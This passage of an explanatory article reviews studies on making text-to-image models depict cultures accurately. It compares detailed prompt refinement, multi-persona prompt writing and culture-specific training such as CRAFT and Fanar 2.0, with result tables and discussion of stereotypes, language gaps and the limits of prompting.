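Jeong and colleagues tested the method on 25 objects, places and customs from each of eight countries, using Stable Diffusion 2. Natives of each country, or people with at least three years' experience of its culture, ranked four pictures from best (1) to worst (4). The pictures came from the original prompt, a prompt with unrefined facts added, a version refined only for clarity, background and purpose, and the full method.

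| Question | Original | Unrefined facts | Background only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the culture | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Object looks natural | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Least offensive | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.13 |
| Matches the description | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

If people had no preference, every average would be 2.5. The full method did best on all four questions, and much of the improvement seems to have come from visual details. Telling the model what a hangari looks like helped more than telling it what one is for. Adding unrefined facts made pictures match the description slightly less well, so longer prompts aren't automatically better.

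The paper reports ratings 18.84% higher than for the original prompts. That figure corresponds to the fall in average rank across the four questions, from 2.71 to 2.20, and doesn't mean that the pictures were 18.84% more accurate. The direct comparison is easier to interpret: the full method beat the original prompt 61% of the time. That is a real advantage, but the original prompt still won about two comparisons in five.

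GPT-4o also scored the pictures, but its scores improved much less, from 0.71 to 0.74 overall. The researchers suspect that the model shares the web's cultural biases. The human rankings deserve more trust because the raters knew the cultures.

### Which countries benefited?

The published averages pool all eight countries, and each country's group was small. The objects also differed in how often they appeared in captions from the kind of data used to train Stable Diffusion 2:

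| Country | Raters | Objects in the rarer half |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 5 | 80% |
| South Korea | 12 | 72% |
| Pakistan | 12 | 60% |
| Germany | 12 | 52% |
| Japan | 6 | 52% |
| India | 7 | 40% |
| China | 7 | 36% |
| United States | 6 | 8% |

(The raters add up to 67, although the paper gives the total as 66.)

Refinement helped rarer objects more. The rarer half had an average improvement score 11.05% higher than the more common half, a statistically significant difference, and the rarest quarter improved most consistently. This makes sense, because Stable Diffusion 2 already drew a recognisable bowl of pho, one of the more common objects, without any description.

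Rarity and country are hard to separate here, though, because Vietnamese and Korean raters judged mostly rare objects, while Americans judged almost none. Some of the difference could also come from how each group ranks pictures. Even so, a Vietnamese user probably has more to gain from a detailed prompt than an American user does.

### Prompts written by personas

*When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025; published in *Findings of the ACL* in 2026) is the closest test of a mild prompt against a detailed one. Its 9,000 generated pictures show people from one country at landmarks that were often in another. They cover the United States, Germany, India, Spain and Vietnam, with 25 landmarks, three age groups, two genders and five prompt languages.

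MosAIG divides the writing of a prompt among several copies of a language model. A moderator assigns personas to three copies: one for the person's country, one for their age and gender, and one for the landmark. Each writes a description, and the three then exchange questions for two rounds. A question from the age and gender persona might be whether an outfit suits a young girl. A final copy condenses the results into a prompt of at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), the limit for one of the image models.

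The simple prompt for one scene described a Vietnamese girl "wearing traditional attire" in front of the Golden Gate Bridge. The personas' version gave her age as 12, called her dress an áo dài, and added the bay's blue water and the bridge's orange-red towers.

Using English prompts, the researchers compared the two approaches in AltDiffusion and a smaller version of FLUX.1-dev:

| Measure | AltDiffusion, simple | AltDiffusion, personas | FLUX, simple | FLUX, personas |
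|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Landmark knowledge (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Gap between groups (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

None of these numbers directly measures cultural accuracy. Image quality reflects realism and variety. The knowledge score tests whether a picture matches its caption better than the same caption with a different landmark. To measure the gap between groups, the researchers changed one attribute in the caption, such as "boy" to "girl", generated a new picture, and measured how much CLIPScore changed. One changed word makes up a smaller part of a long caption, so the gap could shrink even if the model treated boys and girls no more equally. The overall match between pictures and captions didn't improve significantly.

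A manual check of 300 pictures gives more convincing evidence. FLUX omitted the landmark or drew it wrong in 15 of 75 pictures from simple prompts, but in only 2 of 75 from the personas' detailed prompts. Errors in drawing people, including their traditional clothes, fell from 10 to 5. The backgrounds were still wrong in 38 of the 75 pictures from the detailed prompts.

It is unclear whether the personas were necessary. Bhalerao and colleagues didn't try having just one language model write an equally detailed prompt, and they acknowledge that the benefit may come from the added detail alone. Until someone tests this, users have little reason to stage a conversation between three personas.

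### The gaps that remained

Detailed prompts didn't make the models equally good in every language. With the personas' prompts in AltDiffusion, CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 0.31 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, although this version of the model officially supports Hindi. Part of that gap may come from CLIPScore's weakness in Hindi, but the researchers also saw more drawing errors and cultural inaccuracies with Hindi and Vietnamese captions. Vietnamese had the lowest score for landmark knowledge, 0.43 compared with 0.63 for English.

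The person's nationality also made a difference. Hindi captions scored 0.17 when they described Indians and 0.13 when they described Spaniards or Americans. In English, FLUX scored highest with Indian or Vietnamese people at American landmarks (0.34), slightly higher than with Americans there (0.33), and lowest with Vietnamese people at Spanish landmarks (0.28). So a famous landmark may matter more than whether the person and the place share a culture.

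Image quality was highest for adults (0.55) and lowest for older people (0.49). Changing an attribute affected pictures of children most, with a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.19 for adults and 0.18 for older people. The differences between men and women were smaller.

### Who supplies the details?

The quality of a detailed prompt depends on how much its writer knows about the culture. A language model can fill in what the user doesn't know, but the user may then be unable to spot its mistakes. One of Culture-TRIP's final prompts described the degchi, a cooking pot on the study's list for Pakistan, as "traditional Indian". That description seems to have come from a web page about Indian kitchens. Indians do use the pot, so the description isn't exactly false, but it points the image model toward India instead of Pakistan.

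Other details are useless to an image model. The final prompt for a masala dabba, an Indian spice box, mentioned cups "holding the secrets to the recipe's success" and a family tradition, but not the box's shape or material. Anyone using a language model this way should ask for shapes, colours, materials and positions, and delete any other details.

Stereotypes are harder to remove because they are often visual and specific. Both the simple prompts and the instructions for MosAIG's country persona call for traditional clothing. For Germans at Mount Rushmore and the White House, the personas' descriptions included a dirndl and lederhosen, which are mainly Bavarian and which few German tourists wear. Making the costume more accurate doesn't make the scene more typical. The generated images also sometimes showed generic or exaggerated traditional clothing regardless of the person's age. Commercial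 prompt revision can add the same kind of cliché even when the user hasn't requested it.

More details also give the image model more to get wrong. In one case where the simple prompt worked better, the personas had given a Vietnamese girl at the Brandenburg Gate long, curly brown hair "tied back with a nón lá hat", though a nón lá is a conical hat and can't tie back hair.

Even a good description can make a set of pictures too uniform. A jebena should have the right shape in all 20 pictures, but a set in which all 20 Vietnamese women wear an áo dài is stereotyped. Someone who needs a varied set has to write varied prompts, with some of the women in jeans or office clothes.

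### Changing the model instead

Developers can also train an image model on more pictures from the culture. In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) did this for Russian culture with Kandinsky 3.1. They listed about 8,000 items in 17 categories, from samovars and birch trees to writers and cartoon characters, and searched the web in Russian for pictures of them. People then removed unsuitable pictures and wrote detailed captions for the remaining 200,000 or so.

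This approach takes a lot of human labor and computing power. An image-reading model could describe a scene from a cartoon but failed to identify the cartoon. People took 5.23 minutes on average to correct such a caption and 4.52 minutes to write one from scratch, so the team wrote all the captions from scratch. At that rate, 200,000 captions would take about 15,000 hours, not counting review. The training ran on 416 high-end processors.

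Twelve people compared the trained model with other models on 120 prompts about Russian culture. It clearly beat Midjourney 5.2, SDXL, the Russian model YandexART and an older Kandinsky, and was about level with DALL-E 3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new pictures, because Kandinsky 3.1 might have beaten some of those models without them. The paper shows examples from before and after the training, but the twelve people didn't rate them.

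*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for Arabic culture. The team's image generator, Oryx-IG, is part of Qatar's national AI platform. They collected pictures according to a planned list of topics, fine-tuned an existing model on them, and trained it further on preferences between pictures. Deliberate collection makes sense for Arabic because it has more than 400 million speakers but accounts for only about 0.5% of web content.

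Training can introduce cultural errors of its own. Vasilev and colleagues translated their captions into English, where "cosmonaut" often became "astronaut", and some of the resulting cosmonauts wore American flags. Their instructions also allowed pictures with elements of other post-Soviet cultures. Unless the captions name those cultures, the model could learn to present a Georgian or Kazakh custom as Russian. Such a mistake would affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a user can correct a mistake in a prompt in seconds.

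### What no prompt can repair

Describing an object in the prompt works best when the model can build it from parts it has already learned, as with the hangari, and works poorly when the exact appearance matters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, with features that one Chilean rater called "not completly wrong" individually, but that together didn't look like her. Describing her hair and cheeks is unlikely to fix that. The same applies to a particular painting, building or cartoon character that the model hasn't learned.

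How often an object appears in training captions gives some idea of where this will happen. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data is public, Rege and colleagues found that foods mentioned more often got better ratings (correlation 0.59). The correlation was 0.40 for celebrations but close to zero for art, probably because most of the artworks were so rare that their counts hardly differed. Amplifying a model's internal cultural features can't fill such gaps either, because it only strengthens what the model has already learned.

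A prompt also can't help when the model doesn't follow it, as with the temple visitors who kept their shoes on in the study by Nayak and colleagues. Adding a paragraph about temple etiquette may change nothing, though the user can rephrase the request, edit the picture or try another model. Training doesn't always work either for objects the model has never learned. Vasilev and colleagues still got poor results for characters from old films and cartoons, because almost all the available pictures were copies of the same few low-quality frames.
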